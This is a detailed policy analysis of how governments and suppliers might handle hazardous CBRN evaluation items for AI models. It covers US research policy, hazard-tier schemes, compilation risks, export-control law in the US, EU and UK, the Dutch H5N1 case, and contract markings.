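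The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed the executive order the day before. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether, in the meantime, the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

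The United States Government (2026) dropped the lists of agents in its new policy. Work on a biological agent now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, produces or seriously risks producing any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Federal money can't fund this research, and research that could *potentially* meet the definition needs a review first.

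The lead scientist must state in writing whether a project meets either definition. If it might, a review body at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits. This body has at least five qualified members who have no conflict of interest. A single government-wide board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered.

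A government could use the same kind of audit for evaluation items. Suppose authors graded 400 items as low-risk and were wrong about four. An auditor who checks a random quarter of the items, and recognises every mistake, has about a 68% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.75^4), but on average would find only one of the four. An audit this size would show whether authors are grading carelessly, but it wouldn't remove most of the errors, so each error the auditor finds should prompt a wider check.

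Dropping the lists has drawn criticism. Some scientists, including some who want tighter rules, fear that vague wording in the new policy will make it harder to tell what the government will fund, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The American Society for Microbiology objected to how broadly the policy defines its categories, CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the health department's emergency preparedness office, however, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

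A project manager without a science degree can check an evaluation item against a list of hazards, but the list will miss dangers that nobody thought to include, and anyone who reads it learns what to worry about. Judging each item by its possible consequences catches more dangers but requires an expert every time. A sensible compromise is to raise an item's tier automatically when it matches the list and let only experts lower it.

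Much of the new system was not yet in place in autumn 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). On 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes still advised researchers to watch for the NIH guidance.

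### Whether the policy covers evaluation work

The 2026 policy almost certainly does not cover the writing of evaluation questions. It applies to life sciences research, so chemical, radiological and nuclear items are outside its scope, except for some involving toxins of biological origin. Biological items come closer, because the definition of life sciences research includes any study of living organisms, by any method. But dangerous gain-of-function research must be research with a biological agent that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and writing a question about a virus does not involve working with the virus.

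Under the policy, an "information hazard" can count as a negative consequence for society, but this doesn't extend the policy to answer keys. A project has to meet both parts of the definition, and a dangerous document that doesn't come from an experiment meets only the second.

The research policies also mostly exclude purely computational work. The 2024 guidance did not cover it but encouraged scientists to assess it voluntarily, particularly computer models that could directly help design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy allows federal funding for purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration had chosen to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. An interagency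 group will do the monitoring.

An evaluation project could still come under the policy in two ways. If a supplier planned to make or modify an agent to check whether an AI model's design worked, and the work could lead to one of the seven outcomes, the project would need review or be banned. Evaluators who use harmless proxy tasks avoid this problem.

The other way depends on where the supplier works. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The exemption for computational work does not apply to these restrictions. The policy does not settle whether biological evaluations count as life sciences research. If an agency treated them as such, an American contractor could not send part of the work to a subcontractor in a country of concern. The rule would apply equally to harmless and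 dangerous items.

Some suppliers may have to set up a review body anyway. CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance, found that one passage of the policy applies this duty to institutions whose federally funded work could be dangerous gain-of-function research, while another applies it to any institution with federal life science funding. On the broader reading, an evaluation supplier that also holds a federal biology grant would need five qualified reviewers by 16 January 2027. Those reviewers could also grade how hazardous the supplier's evaluation items are, though the policy would not require it.

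The policy also directs research institutions to avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. This provision is the closest the policy comes to a rule for hazardous documents, but it covers only public release. A supplier could send an answer key to 30 translators and graders without violating it.

### Tier schemes for AI and biological data

Since research policy does not cover evaluation items, AI developers and biosecurity researchers have proposed their own schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides information from biological evaluations into what developers can tell the public, what they should share only within trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only if there is high confidence that this is safe. The Forum applies a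 similar rule to its own publications on AI and biology, releasing them only after expert review, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page.

The Forum's scheme requires a justification for releasing material, which reverses the usual approach to research. The 2024 government guidance told scientists to share their findings as fully as they could while managing the risk of misuse, so withholding a result needed justification. The difference makes sense because a research paper is useful only if other scientists read it, whereas a test question works best if no AI developer has seen it.

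The Forum designed its tiers for reports, and they are less suited to the people who produce the material. A translator is neither a member of the public nor part of a trusted network of experts, but may have to read items from the private tier. A government that adopted the three tiers would have to add rules about which jobs give access to each tier.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler scheme, in which each question is either fit to publish or not. The benchmark is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are meant to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as the background someone would need first. Before the release, experts removed questions they considered too sensitive.

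Reviewers had only one chance to get this hazard review right. The review also affected what the benchmark measures. A high score shows that a model knows the surrounding subject, and evaluators have to infer from that whether it knows the dangerous part. A government may accept this for a first screening test, but it will want stronger evidence before restricting a model. The questions removed from the public set still exist, and because they are the most sensitive ones the project produced, someone has to decide who can keep them.

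A third proposal concerns the data used to train biological AI models. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), by a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, proposes five "biosecurity data levels". Most biological data would stay freely available at the lowest level. The strictest controls would apply to the small share that would most help a model learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats biological data as a separate subject for governance, alongside general-purpose AI models and specialised biological tools.

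The name recalls the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use, each of which adds precautions to the one below. It would help if tiers for evaluation items did the same, because a supplier who is unsure could then choose the higher tier without losing any protection. But a data level and an item tier measure different things. A large table of laboratory measurements may be very useful for training a model and almost useless to a person reading it, while the reverse may be true of a one-page rubric.

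### When the set is worse than its items

All these schemes can miss sets of items that are harmless separately but sensitive together. For classified information, the US addresses this in Executive Order 13526 (2009), which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

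Because of the word "additional", this doesn't apply to every large collection. A set of evaluation items shows which dangerous facts matter to an attacker, because experts chose each item with a threat model in mind. A university library holds many more dangerous facts than any benchmark, but it doesn't single out the ones an attacker would need. The 2024 guidance on research addressed the same danger with a question about whether a project consolidated existing information in ways that highlighted weaknesses in public health defences.

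A reviewer who reads one item at a time can't see these relationships. A set of 400 items has 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 possible pairs, which is too many to check. The number of items matters less than what they cover. Fifty questions about the same stage of a process may reveal little more than five would, but five questions that each deal with a different stage, in order, could amount to an outline.

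To check whether a set of items is more hazardous than its parts, a reviewer can mark which obstacles in the threat model each item deals with, then count how many the whole set covers. If the set covers most of them, it should have a higher tier than any single item. The completed chart would itself be very sensitive, so it should stay with the government.

File names, topic tags and difficulty ratings help engineers sort items, but they also make a compiled set more hazardous by showing a reader how the items fit together. A grader who needs only one question and its rubric doesn't need these labels, and removing them has almost no downside.

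The hardest sets to grade are combinations that nobody meant to create. A supplier that works for two governments may hold two sets that each looked acceptable to the government that ordered it. Neither government has reviewed the two sets together, and perhaps neither is allowed to see the other's set. Only the supplier could notice the problem, and unless both governments had required it to keep the sets apart, it would have to do so on its own initiative.

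### Grading four kinds of item

Three tiers are enough to show how the questions work in practice. *Open* items could appear in public. *Limited* items go only to people who need them for their task. *Closed* items go only to named people whom an official has approved individually. The grades below are for single items and are meant to illustrate the reasoning. No government has to use these tiers.

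| Kind of item | New? | Specific? | Fills a gap for an attacker? | Easy to find elsewhere? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question on a principle taught to undergraduates | No | No | No | Yes, in any textbook | Open |
| Troubleshooting question on a harmless proxy task, with its rubric | Partly, if it draws on bench experience | Yes, about harmless work | Slightly, because the skill carries over | In pieces, across papers and forums | Limited |
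| Rubric recording unpublished know-how for a step that usually defeats attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Closed |
| Planning task that covers several stages, with model responses and expert marks | The combination is | Varies by stage | Yes, by linking stages and confirming what is correct | Some parts are, but not the whole | Closed |

The second kind will probably cause the most argument. One reviewer may see ordinary laboratory training where another sees a skill that an attacker would otherwise need months to acquire. Both are right, and the choice of tier depends on how specialised the skill is. Limited is a reasonable default, because an official can release the item later but can't undo a release.

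Different parts of an item can have different tiers. In the third kind of item, the question might be Limited while the rubric is Closed. A translator could then work on the question alone, if the graders are bilingual. In the last kind, the task and the responses need separate reviews, since nobody knows how dangerous a response is until the model has produced it.

An item's tier can also go out of date. A Closed item may become Limited if someone publishes the same information, and an item may have to move up a tier if a new threat model shows that a neglected step is important. The 2026 research policy requires institutions to review each risk mitigation plan at least once a year, and a yearly review would suit evaluation items too. However, raising an item's tier restricts only future access, because everyone who read it under the old tier still knows what it contained.

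Putting every item in the top tier, though it seems safe, would make approval a weaker safeguard for the few that need it. A project would still need translators and graders, so officials would end up routinely approving dozens of people for Closed material.

### Grading material that nobody has read

Every method so far assumes that the reviewer can read the item. If the reviewer doesn't know its language, someone else has to read the item first, before anyone knows how dangerous it is. This problem arises with questions that authors write directly in Korean or Arabic, foreign-language sources that they collect, and AI models' responses in those languages.

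The US government once tried to solve a much larger version of this problem by asking the public to help. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces held about 48,000 boxes of captured documents, mostly in Arabic, and intelligence agencies had too few linguists to review them all. Republicans in Congress wanted the documents released, and in March 2006 the Director of National Intelligence, John Negroponte, began publishing them on a website run by an Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, hoped online volunteers would translate and search them, as Scott Shane reported for the *New York Times* in *Iraqi Documents Are Put on Web, and Search Is On* (2006).

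That spring, United Nations officials persuaded the government to withdraw a document about chemical weapons. In the autumn, the site posted papers on Iraq's nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War. In *U.S. Web Archive Is Said to Reveal a Nuclear Primer* (2006), William Broad of the *New York Times* reported that about a dozen documents contained technical material on bomb-building that, according to nuclear experts, went beyond what was publicly available. The government closed the site on 2 November 2006, after the newspaper asked about the experts' complaints.

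Nobody has shown that an attacker used the papers. Still, the case is a clear example of publishing before reviewing. The plan required that order because the volunteers could only translate documents that were already public.

But a lack of translation does not explain everything, because Broad reported that the site had described one of the papers in English as being about Iraq's nuclear programme. Someone had therefore recognised the subject, and the paper should have gone to a nuclear specialist. Negroponte's office said that strict criteria for posting had already been in place. Applying such criteria requires a reader who knows both the language and the science, or two people who work together closely.

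The large number of documents also made it harder to catch every hazardous one. If a collection of 50,000 documents included 50 hazardous ones and screening caught 95% of those, two or three would still end up on a public website, where anyone could read them.

A CBRN evaluation is much smaller, so the government can treat all unread material as Closed until someone has graded it. The first reader should then be one of the few people already approved for that tier, ideally a scientist who reads the language. This person only needs to write a short note in English on the subject, the level of detail and the likely tier, so that an official can decide whether an ordinary translator can take over.

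Machine translation on an isolated computer can help decide which documents to review first, since it gives a rough idea of their contents without another person reading them. It should only be used to raise a document's priority for review. A translation that looks harmless may have lost the technical term that made the original dangerous, so a person still has to read the original before anyone lowers its tier.

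## Export control of evaluation content

Export law is binding, unlike hazard tiers, which are voluntary. A supplier who emails an answer key to a translator abroad, or shows it to a foreign colleague in the same office, may be committing a crime even if the recipient is trustworthy and nothing leaks. In the United States, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these rules may apply to CBRN prompts, and that evaluators may need extra legal oversight and separate handling procedures for each country.

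Three sets of US rules are relevant to evaluation content, though none was written with AI test questions in mind. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover "dual-use" goods and knowledge, which have both civil and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover weapons and other military items. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers help with foreign nuclear programmes. The EAR are the most likely of the three to apply to an ordinary chemical or biological item, but they do not apply to anything that falls exclusively under one of the other two.

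### Whether an item counts as technology

The EAR's term for controlled knowledge is "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces the definition, which covers information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation or a glimpse of a diagram. The EAR does not cover information outside this definition.

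Most licence requirements apply only if the technology also matches an entry on a published list. The table shows the closest entries in *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of 12 August 2026.

| Entry | Technology covered | Where the sender needs a licence for the entry's main reason for control |
|---|---|---|
| 1E001 | Developing or producing listed pathogens, toxins, their genetic elements and precursor chemicals, among many unrelated materials | Countries outside the Australia Group; every country for two of the toxins |
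| 1E350 | Facilities for producing the listed precursor chemicals | Countries outside the Australia Group |
| 1E351 | Disposing of the listed chemicals, pathogens and toxins | Same as 1E001 |
| 1E355 | Producing certain toxic chemicals named in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Countries that have not joined the convention, except Israel and Taiwan |
| 1E607 | Making, operating or repairing certain military equipment and materials related to chemical and biological agents | Almost every country |

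The 43 members of the Australia Group coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. American suppliers used to need a licence to send technology on listed pathogens and toxins even to members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed that requirement for everything except the two toxins in the table. In 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications to send such goods and technology to members and refused none. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) renumbered the two toxins, so older compliance guides point to the wrong paragraphs. Sanctions and other controls can still apply to a shipment that needs no licence under this table.

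Entry 1E001 covers only "required" technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the part "peculiarly responsible" for giving a product its controlled characteristics. The bureau's example is a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If three production techniques get a manufacturer to 399 MHz and two more are needed to reach 400 MHz, only the last two are "required".

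General laboratory skills are like the first three techniques, because scientists also need them for harmless work. 1E001 therefore probably doesn't cover a rubric for a proxy task, but it probably does cover a rubric on a step peculiar to producing a listed toxin. The step's importance doesn't seem to matter, since in a note about military aircraft, the bureau counts any technology peculiar to making them, "regardless of significance".

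The list does not cover some dangerous content. 1E001 concerns development and production, so it would not normally cover an item about how an attacker might avoid capture. It also does not cover unlisted organisms. Such content may still come under an *end-use control*, which depends on what the recipient intends to do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, current to 7 April 2026, the EAR also cover certain activities related to the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by Americans anywhere in the world.

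In the ITAR, "technical data" means knowledge about military items, such as plans and instructions. Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology* explains that the term excludes information in the public domain and general principles commonly taught in schools and universities. RPI's university guide, *Export Controlled Materials*, gives the traditional dividing line for biology: the arms rules cover agents modified to cause more casualties or crop damage, while the Commerce list covers human, animal and plant pathogens more generally. The State Department made its entry more specific at the end of 2016, and it now names particular agents and covers versions with genetic changes expected to help them overcome defences such as detection or medical treatment. An evaluation item about a natural pathogen will therefore usually fall under the EAR, and one about enhancing it may fall under the ITAR.

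The ITAR also cover "defense services". According to the University of Montana's summary, these include helping or training foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, to design, produce or use military items. A scientist who teaches a foreign grader to recognise correct answers about a military item may be providing a defense service even without handing over any document.

The Energy Department's Part 810 rules cover technology and assistance for producing special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. They give general permission for many activities with listed friendly countries, but enrichment and reprocessing need the department's specific approval whatever the country. Weapon design information is controlled more strictly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government treats it as classified from the moment anyone writes it down, unless officials have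 declassified it, so an unclassified evaluation should not contain any.

### Published facts and fundamental research

Even if an item fits an entry, the EAR exclude technology that is already "published", meaning available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The EAR therefore do not restrict the export of an answer that appears in full in a textbook.

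Publication can also end export control over an item, even if publishing it was unwise. The EAR does not cover the 791 tasks that Scale AI released from its Korean benchmark, whatever they contain, but it could cover some of the 444 tasks the company withheld.

The other main exclusion covers fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. University laboratories rely heavily on this exclusion. Evaluation work will rarely qualify, because governments want their questions kept private.

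A contract clause that bars a laboratory from publishing a rubric, or keeps foreign staff away from it, reduces the chance of a leak but also removes the work from the exclusion. The laboratory may then need a licence before its own foreign researchers can join the project. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes, a general reminder that export law exists, or that the government may classify the results, does not remove the work from the exclusion. The exclusion can apply again once the government has lifted its restrictions and the researchers are free to publish.

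The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a government gives a laboratory a controlled answer key, the key stays controlled even if the laboratory can publish everything it learns from it.

### Sending an item or showing it to someone

Under the EAR, sending technology out of the United States by any means is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, known as a deemed export. A release happens when the person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

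Under the EAR, a deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the stricter ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If a scientist born in Iran later became a Canadian citizen, the release would count as an export to Canada under the EAR and to both countries under the ITAR.

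American rules also continue to apply to a document after it leaves the United States. If an agency in Seoul translates an American rubric and forwards it to a freelancer in Singapore, it has made a "reexport". Whether the agency needs a licence depends on the freelancer's country, and Singapore, unlike South Korea, does not belong to the Australia Group. Foreign technology is exempt if controlled American technology makes up no more than 10% or 25% of its value, depending on the destination. The agency would have to file a report before using this exemption, and a straight translation would almost certainly exceed the limit.

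The best-known prosecution for giving foreign staff access to controlled data involved a government subcontract. The US Air Force hired a Tennessee company to develop plasma devices for controlling drones in flight, and the company passed part of the research to J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project. He also took project material to China, although a university export officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

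A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act, the law that authorizes the ITAR. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of military items. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

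The prosecutors did not need to show that either student had misused anything. But Roth had been warned and went ahead, so his case is a poor guide to the risk for an annotation manager who makes an honest mistake about a colleague's nationality. Such a manager is at more risk from civil penalties than from prosecution, because civil penalties under the EAR do not require proof of intent.

### Encrypted files and foreign administrators

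Suppliers often store files on servers abroad, and the EAR permit this without a licence on four conditions. The technology must be unclassified, it must be encrypted end to end, the encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, and the technology must not be deliberately stored in a country under a US arms embargo. End-to-end encryption means that the text stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it.

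The ITAR have a similar exemption. The June 2026 text of the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* requires the recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorized to receive the data. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020) reported that when the State Department introduced this exemption, Ryan Heidorn, a cybersecurity compliance specialist, warned that true end-to-end encryption was "probably more difficult than you'd think".

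Encryption is useful for backups and archives, but it helps little with daily work. A translator, for example, has to decrypt a rubric to read it. Online annotation platforms, machine translation services and companies that host AI models usually handle readable text on their own servers. If those servers are abroad, the supplier is exporting the text and the exemption does not apply.

If a foreign systems administrator can see only encrypted files and has no key, there is no release. If he has a working password but never opens the file, there is probably still no release, because nothing has revealed the technology to him. But a supplier needs authorisation to give him the password if it knows that doing so would lead to an unlicensed release. The supplier will want logs showing who opened which files, and it would be safer to give the keys only to staff who are already allowed to read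 the files.

### Work done for a government

A government order does not in itself give a supplier permission to export. The EAR have a licence exception for governments, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exceptions* (2019) lists as GOV. It allows US agencies to export items for their own official use, and covers "contractor support personnel" who give an agency scientific or technical help under contract. An employee of an American evaluation firm who sends items to a US government office abroad may well qualify.

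A freelance translator abroad has a much weaker claim to the exception. A separate part of it covers exports that a company makes on an agency's behalf, but the recipient must be a US person. Another part covers official cooperative programmes with foreign governments, which might include joint testing by AI institutes if a formal agreement provides for it. It is unclear from the wording whether a firm that sells finished benchmarks is giving an agency "support", so a supplier should get the agency's view in writing before relying on the exception.

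The US patent office corrected a similar misunderstanding in July 2008. American companies had begun sending details of their inventions to cheaper firms abroad to have patent applications drafted. Some relied on a foreign filing licence, which lets an inventor apply for a patent in another country. The office warned in a public notice that this licence did not authorise anyone to send technology abroad so that a foreign firm could prepare an application for filing in the United States. Companies had to consult the Bureau of Industry and Security before exporting technology for this purpose.

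The current EAR make the same distinction, exempting exports that the patent office has approved and applying the ordinary rules to the rest. By analogy, an agency's permission to share a finished benchmark with a partner institute would not cover sending its drafts to a translation firm in the institute's country.

Standard purchasing terms also make the supplier responsible for export compliance. The Texas A&M Research Foundation's *Standard Terms and Conditions* for federal contracts require suppliers to follow the EAR and ITAR, get any licences they need for technical data or assistance, and give written notice before delivering a controlled commodity. A subcontractor on such terms can't assume that a licence held by a contractor above it covers it too.

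### European and British rules

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has a control list much like the American one, and it covers technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins. It also excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Emailing listed technology out of the EU is an export, and so is letting someone outside the EU open it online. Most listed items can move between member states without a licence, so a French supplier can usually send a rubric to a translator in Poland.

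The EU controls *technical assistance* but has no general deemed export rule. Technical assistance includes training, advice and passing on practical knowledge, in person or remotely. The control can apply to help given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere. The provider needs authorisation if national authorities have told it that the listed items involved may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or certain military uses. If the provider already knows of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. A similar end-use control applies to exports of unlisted items.

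Great Britain kept an earlier version of the EU regulation after Brexit and uses it alongside the Export Control Order 2008. The 2021 version applies in Northern Ireland. Sending listed technology abroad requires a licence, though general licences cover many exports to allies. Showing it to a foreign national in London usually requires no licence, unless the person sharing it knows, or officials have said, that it may be used for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. British controls on technical assistance for such weapons apply whether or not the item is listed.

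Britain also checks many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects when they apply for visas, so a foreign scientist may face that check instead of one for each document. Under official guidance, export controls on files stored online depend on where the sender and intended recipients are, not where the server is.

End-use controls will seldom affect honest evaluation work. A rubric sent to a translator is for testing a model, and nobody involved intends to make a weapon. These controls matter more when a supplier notices something odd, such as a new subcontractor asking for answer keys it doesn't need.

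### The Dutch case

Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper was the clearest test of how European export law applies to written science. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence under the EU's dual-use rules before he could send the manuscript to *Science*. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, he at first refused to apply, though he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000.

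Members of the Dutch parliament accused the government of banning publication. State secretary Henk Bleker replied that there was no longer a publication ban, only a document that needed an export licence, according to the record of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2012). International experts met at a ministry on 23 April to discuss the risks and benefits of publishing, and four days later Bleker announced that he would grant the licence, according to a government letter to the lower house dated 30 May 2012.

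Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, then went to court to establish that scientists should not need export licences to publish. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that Fouchier said he was "stunned".

The court read both of the EU's exclusions narrowly. It did not accept that the work was basic scientific research, because the team had the practical aim of finding out how to make the virus spread through the air. It also did not accept that the paper merely repeated public information, because the researchers had selected and combined public methods in a way that produced something new.

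The ruling left scientists unsure of their legal position. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) had been advising the government on who should judge dual-use research and how. When the government declined to set up a separate advisory committee, the academy complained of "the same uncertainty as before", Erasmus Magazine reported.

On 15 July 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it. It did not decide whether the lower court had been right about the exclusions. That August the Dutch government told an international meeting that the litigation had vindicated its approach. That overstated the result, because the only ruling on the substance had been annulled. Another European court could still adopt the lower court's reasoning.

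### Bare questions and compiled sets

None of these rules makes clear whether a question without its answer is controlled. The American definition of "technology" covers information *necessary* to develop or produce something, and a short question usually supplies none. But if a question describes a procedure in detail and asks why it failed, the description itself may meet that definition.

Multiple-choice questions are the hardest to classify because the correct answer appears among the options even when the answer key is removed. A supplier could argue that the reader learns nothing, since a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. An official could reply that a knowledgeable reader, or a good AI model, could pick out the correct option. The official's argument seems stronger when the reader is an expert. The cautious course is to treat the question as controlled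 if the correct option would be controlled on its own.

A list of topics probably isn't "technology" under export controls, because it contains no instructions. It may still show an attacker where to look, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation for what the combination reveals, but the EAR have no equivalent provision. Read literally, the EAR allow a compiled set to be exported freely if every fact in it is published, however useful the set would be to an attacker. The definition of "required" technology supports this reading, because it covers the decisive technique regardless of how many others accompany it.

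But few evaluation sets contain only published facts. An expert writing an answer key has often chosen one published method over others because it works better, and may not have recorded that judgement anywhere else. If the choice is necessary for production, it could itself be unpublished technology. The Dutch district court reasoned similarly about the H5N1 paper. A supplier should therefore be wary of exporting a set on the grounds that all its sources are public, particularly if the key or rubric ranks methods for producing a listed agent.

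American suppliers can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for advice, but they have to word the request carefully. Under the scope rules of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company can't rely on a classification or advisory opinion as a determination that the EAR apply to an item. An opinion on which control list entry fits an answer key would therefore not settle whether the EAR apply to the answer key at all.

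### Three suppliers

Suppose an American firm has an unpublished rubric on producing a listed pathogen. The pathogen is natural, so the EAR apply and not the ITAR. The table compares three people or groups the firm might use and shows what would change if the firm were European or British.

| Who handles the rubric | American firm | EU or British firm |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean translator in Seoul | This is an export, but it needs no licence for chemical or biological reasons because South Korea is in the Australia Group | This is an export of listed technology, so the firm needs an individual licence or a general one that covers it |
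| A Chinese postdoctoral researcher working as an annotator in the firm's own country | This is a deemed export to China, so the firm needs a licence | The firm usually needs no licence, unless it knows or officials have warned of a weapons purpose |
| Platform administrators in the Philippines | The firm needs a licence if they can read the text, but not if they see only properly encrypted files and hold no keys | Letting them read the text is an export; encrypted storage carries less risk, though the rules differ |

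The firm would, however, need a licence if the rubric concerned either of the two toxins, or if the translator lived in a country outside the group. The country condition affects the choice of languages, because a firm can find many Korean or Japanese translators in member countries, but Farsi or Swahili translators may be harder to find there. The firm would not need a licence for a translator who has settled in the United States as a permanent resident.

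If the rubric concerned an enhanced pathogen covered by the ITAR, the firm would generally need State Department approval for the Korean translator as well. The department would probably refuse approval for the Chinese researcher, since its policy is to deny licences for China. If the researcher had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the EAR would treat the release as an export to Canada and require no licence for the natural pathogen, but the ITAR would still take the researcher's Chinese citizenship into account.

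The firm with offshore staff has the most to organise. Suppose it also has an office in Warsaw. Poland is in the Australia Group, so the office can receive the rubric, but some of its employees may come from countries outside the group. Under the EAR, the office can show them the technology without a new licence if they are permanent and regular employees, the office has procedures to prevent diversion, and one of several further safeguards applies. One such safeguard is a security clearance from the Polish government. Another is a confidentiality agreement together with screening for substantive contacts in countries under a US arms embargo, with records kept for at least five years in most cases.

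Freelance annotators hired for a few weeks would probably not count as permanent and regular employees. The firm would then have to check each person's nationality and apply for a licence, if one is needed, before assigning the work.

### How well export law fits the problem

The three results show why export law is a poor measure of danger. Under the EAR, the firm can send its rubric to an unvetted freelancer in Seoul, yet it needs a licence to show the same page to a Chinese researcher who has worked in its office for years. An American annotator with a history of careless security can read everything without a licence. Nationality may help an official judge the risk of pressure from a foreign government, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular person will lose a laptop or sell a file.

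The export rules on content have similar gaps. They can cover a minor detail about a listed agent and leave out a well-organised attack plan built from public facts. They restrict a private rubric but not one that is already online. An evaluator who relied on export law alone would protect some fairly harmless items and leave some dangerous ones unprotected.

A licence requirement answers part of this criticism because it lets officials review a transfer before it happens, when they can still refuse it or set conditions. In the United States, the Shield, a group chaired by the State Department, reviews licence applications for items controlled because of chemical and biological weapons. The group can consider the purpose and the recipient, so it need not base approval on nationality, even though nationality determines who must apply. Destination also matters for enforcement, since a government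 has less power to recover a file or prosecute a leaker abroad. The bureau dropped most licence requirements for Australia Group members partly because those countries have comparable controls.

Unlike the 2026 US research policy, export law also covers private sharing, so showing an answer key to one person can be an offence. The Dutch government used export law in the H5N1 case, when it had no rule designed for hazardous papers. Ministers later wrote to the Tweede Kamer that each department had handled the case under its own legal responsibilities.

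Export law is worth having, but checking nationality is not a good substitute for assessing hazard. A project needs both export review and hazard review, and it can do them together. The expert who assigns an item's hazard tier has already worked out which agent it concerns, how specific it is and how much of it is public. An export lawyer needs the same facts and can often get them from the expert's short written note without reading the item.

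## Markings and contract terms: how handling duties reach a supplier

A translator at an outside firm has no duty to respect a hazard tier unless a law or contract requires it. Governments usually create that duty in four steps. An official marks a document, the marking determines which handling rules apply, the contract requires the supplier to follow those rules, and a flow-down clause requires the supplier to impose them on its subcontractors.

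Most markings have little force outside government unless a contract backs them. The proposed US rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2025) explains that policies on controlled unclassified information (CUI) apply to contractors only after agencies write them into their requirements, solicitations and contracts. If an official forgets the marking, or the prime contractor leaves the clause out of a subcontract, people further down the supply chain may treat an answer key like any other file without breaking a rule.

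### US classified information and nuclear data

Executive Order 13526 sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. The classification level is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with classification authority must be able to describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight subject categories. One of these is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

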